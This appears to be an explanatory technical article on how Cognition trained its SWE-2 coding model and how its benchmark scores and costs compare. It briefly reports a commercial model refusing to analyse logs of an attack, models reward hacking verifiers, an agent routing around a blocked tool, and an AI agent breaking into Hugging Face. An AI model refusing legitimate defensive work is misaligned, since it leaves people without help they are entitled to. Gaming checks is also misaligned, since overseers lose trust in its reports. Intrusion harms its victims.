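Training with the combined reward from the beginning produced a worse model, which was very fast but missed real bugs because its analysis was shallow. With two phases, SWE-check caught up with Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks like those in its training, closing a gap of 0.09 in F-score. On bugs collected from Cognition's own code, the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.29, so the model was still well behind on unfamiliar bugs. During the second phase, the model at first got faster with little loss of quality, then quality began to drop more noticeably. Cognition chose where to stop based on how people used the product.

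Cognition applied a cost penalty in the same run that improved SWE-2's coding, yet the model became both cheaper and better. The most likely explanation is that K3 could already turn extra work into solved tasks, because its earlier RL at Moonshot AI had done much the same job as SWE-check's first phase. When a model is still bad at a task, extra work rarely leads to success, so the easiest way for it to earn more reward under a cost penalty is to stop sooner.

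The size of the penalty may also matter. Cognition set SWE-2's penalties according to how much K3 gained from extra spending. It based SWE-check's penalty on how long users would wait, so an unskilled model might not have gained enough from taking more time to offset the penalty. The small penalty at the max level may also have helped SWE-2 keep learning from long rollouts.

### A baseline that gives long rollouts more weight

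RL also has a problem with noise. Each update rests on a small sample of rollouts, and luck affects which of them succeed. To reduce the noise, a training program normally subtracts a **baseline**, *b*, from every reward. The update from one rollout is then:

(*R* − *b*) × *g*

*g* is the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to make that rollout more likely. The update makes the rollout more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. The average of *g* over all the rollouts the model might produce is zero, because their probabilities always add up to 1 and raising some means lowering others. Subtracting the same fixed number from every reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001) showed that it affects only the noise.

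The usual choice for *b* is the average reward of several attempts at the same task. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), this is the best choice only if the reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of the gradient. SWE-2's rewards don't meet this condition because longer rollouts, which tend to have larger gradients, also cost more and so lose more reward.

Cognition has used a length-weighted baseline since SWE-1.6 and reports that it makes training significantly more stable. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, derive such a baseline in three steps:

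1. The noise depends on the average of (*R* − *b*)² × |*g*|², where |*g*| is the size of the gradient. Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives the best baseline, the average of |*g*|²*R* divided by the average of |*g*|². This is an average reward in which rollouts with large gradients count for more.
2. Measuring |*g*| separately for every rollout is impractical. But each token contributes its own small gradient, and if these point in unrelated directions and have similar sizes, their squares add up, like the sides of a right-angled triangle. |*g*|² is then proportional to the rollout's length.
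3. Replacing |*g*|² with the length *L* gives *b* = Σ*L*ᵢ*R*ᵢ / Σ*L*ᵢ, where Σ means the sum over all rollouts in the group.

Consider three medium-effort rollouts of one task, with invented lengths and a cost of five cents per thousand tokens:

| Rollout | Length | Reward | Reward minus plain average | Reward minus length-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10,000 tokens | 0.90 | +0.57 | +1.14 |
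| Success | 20,000 tokens | 0.80 | +0.47 | +1.04 |
| Failure | 70,000 tokens | −0.70 | −1.03 | −0.46 |

The plain average is 0.33, and the length-weighted baseline is (10 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.80 − 70 × 0.70) / 100 = −0.24. With the plain average, the long failure dominates the update because it has 70% of the tokens and the training program pushes each of them down hard. The length-weighted baseline balances the upward and downward pushes across all 100,000 tokens. It also lowers the noise measure from the first step, calculated with length in place of |*g*|², by 40%.

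Length is only a rough substitute for the size of the gradient. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives a baseline with the same structure but weights each reward by the squared gradient. The difference could be considerable in code, where many tokens, such as closing brackets and repeated names, are easy to predict. When the model assigns a token a probability near 1, that token's gradient is close to zero, so a long rollout with a lot of routine code adds less noise than you would expect from its length.

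Small groups cause another distortion. In the example, the long rollout carries 70% of the weight in the baseline its own reward is compared with. If it had been the only success, with a reward of 1 against two zeros, the baseline would have been 0.70 and its reward would have exceeded that by only 0.30, compared with 0.67 under a plain average. The method can therefore weaken the training signal from a long, difficult success, although the effect shrinks in larger groups where no single rollout dominates.

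On mathematics problems, Hao and colleagues compared their length-weighted method with GRPO, a widely used RL method that subtracts the plain average. Average scores per attempt were close, at 50.0% for their method and 50.2% for GRPO on the AIME 2025 competition. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, their method scored 85.3% and GRPO 81.3%. The model had scored 83.3% on that measure before RL, so GRPO slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve, while their method widened it. Entropy also stayed higher with their method, which matters to Cognition after its trouble with entropy collapse.

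The comparison does not test the baseline alone, because GRPO also divides each result by the spread of rewards in the group. Hao and colleagues used fresh rollouts for every update, whereas Cognition's asynchronous runs train on rollouts that are a few steps old. But attempts at a coding task can range from a quick fix to hours of failed debugging, and the more their lengths vary, the more a length-weighted baseline can reduce the noise.

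## September 2026: training data, verifiers and computing

Calculating a reward takes almost no computing. Most of the resources in RL for a coding agent go to producing the rollouts, because a model writes one token at a time. A rollout with 40,000 tokens of output takes up to 40,000 passes through the model, and each pass can't start until the previous one finishes. The program that updates the parameters already has the finished text, so it can process thousands of tokens at once. Cohere (2026), a Canadian AI company, puts the rollouts' share of RL's resources at up to 85%. At that share, doubling the speed of the rollouts would cut the total by more than 40%, compared with less than 8% for doubling the speed of the updates.

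Kimi K3 made the problem harder because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as SWE-1.7's base model. Each token uses only a few of the experts, but with many rollouts in progress at once, nearly every expert is in use, so the chips must fetch nearly all the parameters from memory on every pass. The parameters also take up memory that could otherwise hold more rollouts. Cognition nevertheless reports a throughput (the number of tokens generated per second) similar to SWE-1.7's, which is impressive if the comparison is per chip.

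### Four-bit numbers

A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, commonly 16 in training. FP8 uses eight, and NVFP4, a format from NVIDIA, uses four. Those four bits can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus their negatives. To cover larger and smaller numbers, each group of 16 parameters shares an eight-bit scaling factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per parameter.

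| Format | Bits per parameter | Size of 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 5.6 TB |
| FP8 | 8 | 2.8 TB |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 1.6 TB |

Numbers stored in fewer bits take less time to fetch, and recent NVIDIA chips also calculate faster with them. Baronio and colleagues switched SWE-1.6's rollouts to NVFP4 and got two to three times the throughput of BF16 or FP8.

The drawback is rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* gives the example of storing 3.2 as 3 because the nearest available values are 3 and 4. An error of 0.2 may do little harm by itself, but errors accumulate across layers and training steps.

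Cognition dealt with this through **quantization-aware training**, which exposes the model to the rounding during training. The training program keeps a precise copy of every parameter. Suppose one of them is 3.2. The program rounds it to 3, runs the calculation, and uses the result to update the precise copy. If each update adds 0.05, the rounded value stays at 3 for several steps and jumps to 4 once the precise copy has passed 3.5. Without that copy, the parameter would never move, because 3.05 would round back to 3 every time. The other parameters adjust to the rounded values, so the model still works when the rollout chips use only the four-bit version.

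Training at this precision is sensitive to the details of the arithmetic. Cursor also used NVFP4 to train Composer 2. According to Machine Learning at Scale's *cursor composer 2 report deep dive*, Cursor found that faster, approximate division made training break down after about a hundred RL steps, so it used exact division instead. It also kept eight-bit numbers for the calculations done only in training.

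### A small model that drafts for the large one

Cognition also sped up text generation with a draft model, a technique known as **speculative decoding**. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used program for running language models, describes the basic procedure as follows. A small, fast model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which it can do because the proposed text already exists. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one and continues.

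The standard rule for accepting a token makes sure that the small model's preferences do not leak into the result. If the small model gave the token a probability of *q* and the large model gives it *p*, the large model accepts it with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is larger. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens:

| Next token | Small model (*q*) | Large model (*p*) | Chance of acceptance |
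|---|---|---|---|
| "edit" | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| "search" | 20% | 40% | 100% |

The small model proposes "edit" 80% of the time, and the large model accepts three quarters of those proposals, so "edit" is the output 60% of the time. The large model replaces the rejected proposals with "search", which brings "search" to 40%. These percentages match the large model's own probabilities. RL needs this match because the training program would otherwise be learning from another model's choices.

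The gain depends on how often the large model agrees. If it accepts each proposed token with the same probability *a*, and the small model proposes *k* at a time, one pass produces on average

(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*)

tokens, counting the one that the large model adds itself. With three proposals and 80% acceptance, that is 2.95 tokens per pass. At 50% it is 1.88.

A draft model trained once, before the run, would drift towards the lower figure, because RL keeps changing the large model. Cognition therefore trained its draft model online, updating it during the run. This required no extra data generation, because every new rollout is a sample of the large model's current output. Baseten's *Live draft model training for speculative decoding* reports that retraining on live traffic raised the median acceptance rate by 20%. Baseten runs models for other companies, so its draft models mostly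 had to keep up with changing requests. In RL the large model changes as well, so the benefit could be greater.

Longer drafts soon stop helping. vLLM (2026) found that on one DeepSeek model, the first of seven proposed tokens was accepted more than 70% of the time and the seventh less than 10%. Checking tokens that end up rejected adds almost no time while the chips are waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. But with 100 rollouts and seven proposals each, the large model has to check 700 tokens in every pass. LMSYS (2026) explains that beyond some point this checking takes more time than it saves. The technique is most useful when few rollouts are running, for instance when the last slow ones hold up a batch.

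### Reading and writing on the same chips

Whenever the agent opens a file or runs the tests during a rollout, the model must process the new text before it can write its next command. The same chips handle both steps, and if they process the new text at once, the other rollouts on those chips may have to pause.

Cognition improved the scheduling of this work for SWE-2. One way to raise throughput is to delay reading test results so that the model can process several together. If four short results arrive within a second of each other, the chips can fetch the parameters once for all four. Those rollouts wait a little longer, but the others are interrupted once instead of four times. A user would notice the delay in a live product, but no user is waiting during training, so total output per hour matters more than the speed of any one rollout.

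Since SWE-1.6, Cognition has sent all of a rollout's requests to the same group of chips, so that the earlier text is still in their cache and doesn't have to be processed again.

### Why the two programs have to agree

The rollout program and the training program can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, as they did for SWE-1.7. This is called **train–inference mismatch**. One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which numbers are added. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) explains that rollout and training programs add the same numbers in different orders because they do different jobs and so split up the work differently.

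A mixture-of-experts model magnifies such differences. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a tiny change in the router's scores sends the token to a different expert, and the output can change much more. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies this as the main source of mismatch in such models. K3 has hundreds of experts per layer, so there are many chances for near ties.

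Small differences add up over a long rollout. Suppose the probabilities that the two programs assign to each token differ by about 1%, in random directions. Over 10,000 tokens, the differences in log-probability typically add up to about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the two probabilities for the whole rollout may differ by a factor of nearly three.

Subtracting a baseline keeps the updates correct on average only if the rollouts come from the same probabilities that the training program uses. If the rollout program picks an action 60% of the time and the training program gives it a probability of 58%, the pushes for and against that action no longer cancel, and the model may shift towards or away from it for reasons unrelated to reward. The next rollouts come from the shifted model, so the error can compound. *IsoExec* cites experiments by the Chinese company ByteDance in which this mismatch alone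 destabilised two common RL methods. Zhou, Sadhukhan and colleagues had the same problem when they sped up rollouts by letting the model attend to only part of the earlier text.

Before SWE-1.7, Cognition had used three remedies in smaller runs. Importance sampling reweights the tokens. Routing replay records which experts the rollout program chose and makes the training program use the same ones. Quantization-aware training reduces mismatch by having the training program calculate with the same rounded parameters as the rollout program. SWIFT's *Router Replay (R2/R3)*, part of the manual for a training toolkit, calls the first two complementary, since replay removes a source of the difference and importance sampling corrects for what remains. In ByteDance's experiments, the success of corrections by weighting depended on careful calibration, which is a good reason to make the programs agree.

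Cognition reports a lower mismatch for SWE-2 than for SWE-1.7, and credits the NVFP4 and FP8 calculations together with quantization-aware training. Faster rollouts usually worsen the match, as they did with SWE-1.6, so a better match on a much larger model suggests progress in the engineering. Other causes of instability remained, and in November Cognition wrote that swings in rollout length had often destabilised its training before SWE-2.1.

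### Three times as many environments

An RL environment is a complete practice task, consisting of a project in a sandbox, a request, tools and a verifier. Cognition tripled its number of environments for SWE-2. It could not simply reuse Moonshot AI's environments. According to 许 (2026), in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*, a Chinese article on K3's technical report, Moonshot AI published the model's weights but did not release all of its training data or reward models. The article also reports that Moonshot AI's sandboxes for the original training used 1,505,678 different images, which are templates with an operating system and software already installed.

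A stronger base model needs new tasks because many of the old ones are too easy for it. Many tasks that were hard for SWE-1.7 were probably easy for K3 from the start. If a model solves a task half of the time, eight attempts will almost certainly include both successes and failures, and RL can learn from the difference. If it solves the task 95% of the time, all eight attempts succeed in about two cases out of three. SWE-2's cost penalty would still favour the cheapest of the eight, so the model could learn to solve the task at lower cost, but it would learn little about solving harder problems.

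More training tasks help only if the tasks are sound. For SWE-1.7, Cognition had built a pipeline that ran automated tests on every task, removed tasks that taught the model little, and made the rest harder to cheat on.

### Extra instructions laid over a task

Cognition also added **instruction-following overlays**, which are extra user constraints on an existing task. For the midnight bug, the original request might be to correct the dates in the order export. An overlay could also require the agent to install no new packages, leave the invoice code alone and describe the change in one sentence. The verifier would then check the package list, the changed files and the closing message as well as the dates. A rollout that corrected every date but edited the invoice code would fail.

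Overlays make each environment more useful with little extra work, since the same bug can appear with many different sets of constraints. They also work against K3's excessive proactiveness, because the model loses its reward whenever it oversteps an instruction. Learning to stay within instructions should also raise FrontierCode scores, because that benchmark checks the scope of a change.

The constraints have to fit the task. If the midnight bug came from a function in the invoice code, an instruction to leave that code alone would make every honest attempt fail. A program can easily check which files changed, but checking whether a solution follows "keep it simple" takes judgement, so overlays may work best for teaching a model to follow instructions that a program can check.

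### Using earlier checkpoints to strengthen the verifiers

Cognition trained SWE-2 by RL alone, so everything the model learned at this stage, including any reward hacking, came through the rewards. If the model finds a shortcut that the verifier accepts in, say, one attempt out of a hundred, a person reading a few rollouts would probably miss it, but training would make it more common.

Cognition used earlier checkpoints of SWE-2, copies of the model saved during training, to find such weaknesses. It calls this process a flywheel that hardens the verifiers step by step. In outline, a checkpoint attempts the tasks, and the developers look for solutions that passed without doing the intended work. They tighten the verifiers, continue training with the improved versions and repeat the process with a later checkpoint. The shortcut that appears in one of every hundred attempts would show up about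 ten times in a thousand.

A checkpoint is better than an outside tester at finding the shortcuts this particular model is inclined to take, and it finds subtler ones as the model improves. But the method can miss flaws that no checkpoint has encountered yet, and someone still has to recognise a bad solution that passed. Tightening a verifier too much can also make it reject correct work, as happened with the `get_annotation` tests.

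Shortcuts can be hard to define. Cognition's staff noticed that SWE-2 was more willing than its predecessors to look for another route when the obvious one was blocked. In one case, it could not connect to another tool, so it reconstructed the data it needed from the history of a Slack channel it already had permission to read. Cognition considers this resourceful and within the user's boundaries. A verifier that penalised every unexpected route would train this ability away, but one that checked only the final answer would also reward routes the user had forbidden.

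## September 2026: the published scores and costs

When Cognition launched SWE-2, it published results on four benchmarks for SWE-2, its base model Kimi K3, its predecessor and four competitors: xAI's Grok 4.6, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 73.0% | 92.8% | 27.3% |
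| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.0% | 67.5% | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 67.4% | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | 72.7% | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 74.1% | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| SWE-1.7 | 42.0% | 37.7% | 81.5% | 7.6% |

SWE-2 came first of the seven on Terminal-Bench 2.1, second on DeepSWE, third on FrontierCode and fourth on Terminal-Bench 4. It beat Fable 5.1 on two tests, nearly matched it on a third and scored less than half as much on the fourth.

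### What DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench test

DeepSWE 1.1 has 113 tasks, each a long piece of work on an existing software project. According to the announcement, *DeepSWE v1.1*, the agent gets a copy of the project from which the benchmark's developers have deleted all later history, so it can't look up the real solution. The agent commits its changes to a separate branch. The grading program then applies those changes to a fresh copy of the project in another container and runs the tests. Only the committed code moves to the new container, so tampering with the test tools in the original one wouldn't help the agent. The testing firm Artificial Analysis explains how it ranks coding agents in a Japanese-language document, *Coding Agent Indexの方法論*, which says the agent has no internet access during the attempt apart from its connection to the model.

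DeepSWE grades a solution only as a pass or a fail, whereas FrontierCode also includes a maintainer's verdict on scope and design. In the midnight-bug example, the elegant fix that also changed how the shop dated its invoices would pass a DeepSWE-style test if the tests checked only the order export. This is probably one reason most models in the table score about 20 points higher on DeepSWE.

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a job to complete using a command line, then runs tests to check whether the job is done. The jobs go well beyond repairing software projects. One task in version 4.0, "gsea-proteomics", is named after a statistical method for finding patterns among groups of genes, applied here to protein measurements. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks and is far harder than version 2.1. Six of the seven models scored between 88% and 93% on 2.1, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart.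 The same six scored between 20% and 58% on 4.0.

### How much a gap of 0.9 points means

Cognition's headline claim was that SWE-2 scored "within one point" of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode. Both scores are averages over a limited number of attempts, so repeating the test would give slightly different results.

According to Epoch AI, a FrontierCode score is the average of five attempts at each of the 100 tasks. For simplicity, we assume that the attempts are independent and that each scores either 0 or 1. The second assumption is close to the truth, since solutions that meet all the blocking criteria usually earn more than 90% of the marks.

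If a model solves a task with probability *p*, luck contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) to each attempt. A task that the model always solves or always fails contributes nothing, and one that it solves half the time contributes 0.25. The calculation uses the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the tasks, which I'll call *W*.

Results from another benchmark give an idea of its size. Together AI's *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE* (2026), a comparison by a company that runs open models for customers, reports that K3 solved 68.5% of tasks in one attempt and 82.0% when it had two. The difference of 13.5 points is the chance that a first attempt fails and a second succeeds, which is exactly the average of *p*(1 − *p*). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two figures are 72.7% and 81.0%, a difference of 8.3 points. The middle of these values is about 0.11. If *W* is similar on FrontierCode, then:

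- The standard error of one model's score is √(0.11 / 500) = 0.015, or 1.5 points.
- The standard error of the difference between two models is √2 times as large, or 2.1 points.
- The 95% range for the difference is 0.9 ± 4.1 points. Fable 5.1 could really be 5 points better on these tasks, or SWE-2 could be 3 points better.

Two equally good models would differ by 0.9 points or more about two thirds of the time. Without other evidence, SWE-2 would have about a one in three chance of actually being the better model on these 100 tasks. To establish a gap of 0.9 points with reasonable confidence, Cognition would have to run each model about 100 times on every task.

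This calculation covers only chance variation on a fixed set of tasks. A customer's work consists of different tasks, and another 100 tasks of the same kind might suit one model better. Part of that variation cancels out because both models are tested on the same tasks. If the two models' solve rates on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.7, which is a guess, the standard error of the difference rises to about 3.6 points and the 95% range to ±7.

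Reporting only the score from each model's highest-scoring effort level adds a smaller distortion. If a model had three equally good levels, luck would raise its published score by about 1.3 points on average, which is more than the gap between SWE-2 and Fable 5.1. The effect is smaller when one level is clearly best, and it raises both models' scores.

"Within one point" accurately describes the measured averages, but FrontierCode showed only that there was no clear difference between the models. The real difference could still be three or four points in either direction.

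### SWE-2's place on the leaderboard

By the same calculation, SWE-2's leads over K3 (5.8 points) and SWE-1.7 (8.0 points) on FrontierCode are too large to be explained by luck in the attempts. Luck could explain its smaller leads over Grok 4.6 (2.0) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2.5), and its deficit to GPT-6 Astra (3.3). SWE-2 is third in the table, but its actual rank could be anywhere within a group of five models.

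The table also leaves out some strong competitors, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5. In its post, Cognition says SWE-2 matches both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode and DeepSWE. In LLM Reference's wider table, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI ranked above SWE-2. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 4.6 points higher than SWE-2, a gap of just over two standard errors.

SWE-2 did better against models from other companies. In FrontierCode 1.1 results that Cognition published in late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 47.5% and Grok 4.7 scored 47.6%. Grok 4.7 scored slightly lower than its predecessor, Grok 4.6, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point mean little on this benchmark.

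### The gain over Kimi K3

SWE-2 scored higher than K3 on all four tests:

| Benchmark | Gain over K3 | Share of K3's failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 5.8 points | 10% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 4.5 points | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 4.5 points | 38% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 5.8 points | 7% |

Cognition's training very probably improved the model, because gains of about the same size on four separate tests are unlikely to be luck. Some of these gains would be doubtful on their own. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, and a gain of 4.5 points would be less than two standard errors with three attempts at each task, the number Artificial Analysis uses.

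It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the model alone, because the two columns may come from different set-ups. Cognition's DeepSWE scores for K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol are identical to those in Together AI's July comparison, and its Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for both match those Moonshot AI published with K3. Cognition probably copied these figures and ran only its own models. The testers may have used different harnesses, time limits or numbers of attempts, and any of these could account for a point or two of the difference.

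On DeepSWE, SWE-2 scored 35.3 points higher than SWE-1.7, and its new base, K3, was already 30.8 points ahead before Cognition trained it. On FrontierCode, Cognition's training accounted for most of the 8-point gain, adding 5.8 points to K3's 2.2-point lead over SWE-1.7.

SWE-1.7 was almost level with K3 on Cognition's own benchmark but far behind it on an outside one. Cognition's training may be best at teaching the careful, limited changes that FrontierCode rewards and DeepSWE ignores. It may also have fitted the model to FrontierCode's style of grading, which would produce the same pattern. SWE-2's gains are about as large on the three outside tests as on FrontierCode, so this second possibility is less of a concern for SWE-2.

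### The gap on Terminal-Bench 4

All seven Terminal-Bench 4 scores correspond to whole numbers of successes in 330 attempts, so each score in Cognition's table almost certainly comes from five attempts at each of the 66 tasks. If so, K3 succeeded 71 times, SWE-2 90 times and Fable 5.1 184 times. The 28.5-point gap between SWE-2 and Fable 5.1 is about eleven standard errors, with the same value of *W* as before.

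Cognition's training cut K3's gap to Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode from 6.7 points to 0.9. It closed about a sixth of K3's 34.3-point gap to Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4. SWE-2 also trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 10 points on that test, but beat Sol on the other three.

This gap doesn't show up on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, where SWE-2 scored 92.8% and Fable 5.1 scored 91.4%. The two models seem equally good at easier command-line jobs, but Fable 5.1 succeeds twice as often on the harder ones.

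How close SWE-2 appears to the leading models therefore depends on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis gives DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 equal weight in its index of coding agents, along with a third test in which agents answer questions about a codebase. Cognition's figures for the first two tests average 50.2% for SWE-2, 55.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 61.6% for Fable 5.1 and 66.0% for GPT-6 Astra. FrontierCode and DeepSWE are more relevant to a company that wants an agent to change code in established projects, while Terminal-Bench is more relevant to one that wants an agent for unfamiliar technical work.

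### What the 64% figure measures

Cognition's claim that SWE-2 is 64% cheaper than Fable 5.1 refers to the average cost of a rollout on FrontierCode 1.1 Main. The two models' scores there are so close that the saving per point scored is almost the same, at 63%. The saving may differ on other work. On Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 would need about twice as many attempts as Fable 5.1 for the same number of successes, so a 64% saving per attempt would shrink to about 26% per success.

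The average cost has a sampling error too. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses records of coding-agent sessions, found that the median session cost $0.79 but the average was $11.80, because a few very long sessions accounted for most of the spending. The most expensive 1% cost $209 or more each. If FrontierCode rollout costs are even partly this skewed, a few rollouts can noticeably shift the average.

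Token prices give a different figure. Popular AI (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, listed OpenAI's prices as of 4 September, and Cognition lists SWE-2 at the same rates that Moonshot AI charges for K3. The last column applies these prices to the rollout from the start of this account, with 2 million tokens of cached input, 200,000 of new input and 40,000 of output:

| Model | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Example rollout |
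|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | $3 | $0.30 | $15 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $0.40 | $20 | $2.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $6.00 |

SWE-2's tokens cost exactly 70% less than GPT-6 Astra's and 70% less than Fable 5's. A saving of "up to 70%" fits these token prices, but the measured saving on finished rollouts is 64%.

Comparing total costs with token prices shows whether a model saves money through cheaper tokens or by using fewer of them. Cognition puts SWE-2's cost at 25% of GPT-6 Astra's. At equal token use it would be 30%, so SWE-2 must have used about a sixth fewer tokens, weighted by price. If Fable 5.1 charged the same per token as Fable 5, SWE-2's cost of 36% of Fable 5.1's would mean that SWE-2 used about a fifth more tokens and saved money only through its lower price.

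K3 had a similar cost advantage before Cognition trained it. In a separate test on DeepSWE, Together AI found that K3 cost $4.65 per rollout, 65% less than Fable 5 at $13.41. Fable 5 solved slightly more tasks, 69.9% against 68.5%. Together AI sells access to open models, so it benefits when they look cheap, but the costs are based on public prices.

Together AI's comparison of K3 with GPT-5.6 Sol also gives a figure of 64%, which is easy to confuse with Cognition's. Together AI's figure is for K3's saving per solved task, and it seems to be a mistake. Sol cost $8.37 per rollout, or $11.51 per solved task at the solve rates given earlier. K3 cost $6.79 per solved task, which is a saving of 41%. A saving of 64% matches Together AI's figures for Fable 5.

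The headline comparison also depends on effort levels. If both models ran at their best-performing level, Fable 5.1 might still score 50.0% at a lower, cheaper one. If that level cost half as much, for example, SWE-2 would be 28% cheaper for the same score. A fair comparison needs each model's score and cost at every effort level.

### Savings from fewer steps

At medium effort, SWE-2 took 58% fewer steps than SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode 1.1 Main and cost 81% less.

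Cost fell by a larger proportion than the number of steps because an agent sends all its accumulated text back to the model at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, the total text the model reprocesses in a rollout of *n* steps is proportional to *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Halving the number of steps therefore cuts this total to about a quarter.

Rereading is also the largest part of the bill. In the sessions that SyFI TraceLab analysed, cached input made up 58.6% of spending, new input 30.5% and output only 11.0%, even though cached tokens cost about a tenth as much as new ones. Applying those shares to SWE-1.7 gives an estimate of what fewer steps would save if token prices and the text added per step stayed the same:

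| Model and effort | Mean steps | Rereading (SWE-1.7 = 100) | Estimated cost (SWE-1.7 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | 127 | 100 | 100 |
| SWE-2, medium | 53 | 17 | 27 |
| SWE-2, high | 80 | 39 | 49 |
| SWE-2, max | 98 | 59 | 67 |

The estimated saving for medium is 73%, and Cognition measured 81%. Fewer steps would therefore explain most of the reduction. The remaining drop, from 27% to 19% of the original cost, has to come from shorter steps, cheaper tokens or both. The estimate probably slightly overstates the effect of fewer steps, because SWE-1.7 compacts its context on long rollouts and so has less to reread. If the context did not grow at all, 58% fewer steps would save only 58%.

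SWE-2 also saved money by opening fewer files before its first edit, which came at a median of step 18 instead of 48. Files that an agent opens early cost the most because they stay in its context for the rest of the job. At SWE-2's list prices, a 5,000-token file opened at step 5 would cost about 9 cents over a 53-step rollout and about 20 cents over a 127-step one.

Cognition's staff noticed other changes when they used SWE-2. It wrote better tests of whole features, worked an answer out again when someone challenged it instead of repeating it, and checked users' theories about a bug before agreeing with them. These are impressions from the company that made the model, and it gave no measurements to support them. But they and the higher scores suggest that SWE-2 did not save steps by skipping checks.

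SWE-2 generates text more slowly than SWE-1.7. Pan and colleagues reported that SWE-1.7 ran at 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, while Cognition gave SWE-2's speed in November as 60. If both models write the same amount per step, SWE-2 at medium writes 42% as much text at 6% of the speed, so the writing takes about seven times as long. A job with 40 seconds of writing for SWE-1.7 would take SWE-2 more than four and a half minutes, plus the time to run commands and tests.

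### What Devin users pay

Cognition sells SWE-2 only through Devin, so the 64% saving against Fable 5.1 depends on a price that Cognition set itself. Cognition calculates costs from public list prices, so it probably used $3, $15 and $0.30. If it had doubled that price, the saving would have been 28% with no change in either model. The price is at least plausible, since it matches what Moonshot AI charges for K3.

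The comparison also depends on competitors' prices. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 for new input and $30 for output in July, and $4 and $20 in early September. On 21 November, its price in Devin went back up to $5 and $30, which increased SWE-2's discount on output tokens compared with Sol from 25% to 50%.

Few users had paid the list price for SWE-2 by early December. Cognition made the model free in Devin Desktop and Devin CLI until 30 November for customers on self-serve plans, the ones that people can sign up for without a sales contract. The prices after that are:

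| Period | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Example rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 30 November 2026 | Free | Free | Free | $0 |
| 1 to 31 December 2026 | $0.50 | $0.05 | $2.50 | $0.30 |
| From 1 January 2027 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $1.80 |

The free period did not cover Devin's cloud sessions. On the Teams plan, however, every member can choose a free mode that runs on SWE-2, with up to two cloud sessions at a time, according to Devin's guide to its plans.

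Users also pay for a Devin plan. The individual Pro plan is listed at $20 a month, the Max plan, which has a larger usage allowance, at $200, and Teams at a minimum of $80. Cognition deducts from each paid plan's allowance based on the model and the number of tokens a request uses. Free models don't count against the allowance. Once it runs out, customers can buy extra usage at the model's list price.

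In November, a Pro subscriber could give a job to SWE-2 at no extra cost, while the same job with Fable 5.1 used up part of the allowance. That made SWE-2 a far better bargain than it appeared from the benchmark, but only while Cognition chose to cover the cost. From January, a customer who has used up the allowance will pay $1.80 for the example rollout, six times the December price.

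## July to November 2026: concerns about a Chinese base model

Devin's customers include banks and aerospace companies, and SWE-2 began as the work of a company in Beijing. A Chinese base model raises several concerns, and each needs its own evidence:

- The model may repeat Chinese state propaganda.
- It may carry out requests that other models refuse on human-rights grounds, such as building a tool to track members of a minority.
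- It may write less secure code for some users, such as American government agencies.
- A company that builds on the model may come to depend on a foreign supplier.

Anyone can run a Chinese model's published weights on their own servers and process text there without sending it to China. Customers of Moonshot AI's own service, by contrast, send their code to a company in Beijing. Pan and colleagues reported that Cognition offered SWE-1.7 through Cerebras, an American company, rather than through Moonshot AI.

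An AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A commercial model refused on safety grounds to analyse the logs of the attack, so the staff ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines. According to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier*, Hugging Face did not have to send any sensitive logs or credentials to another company.

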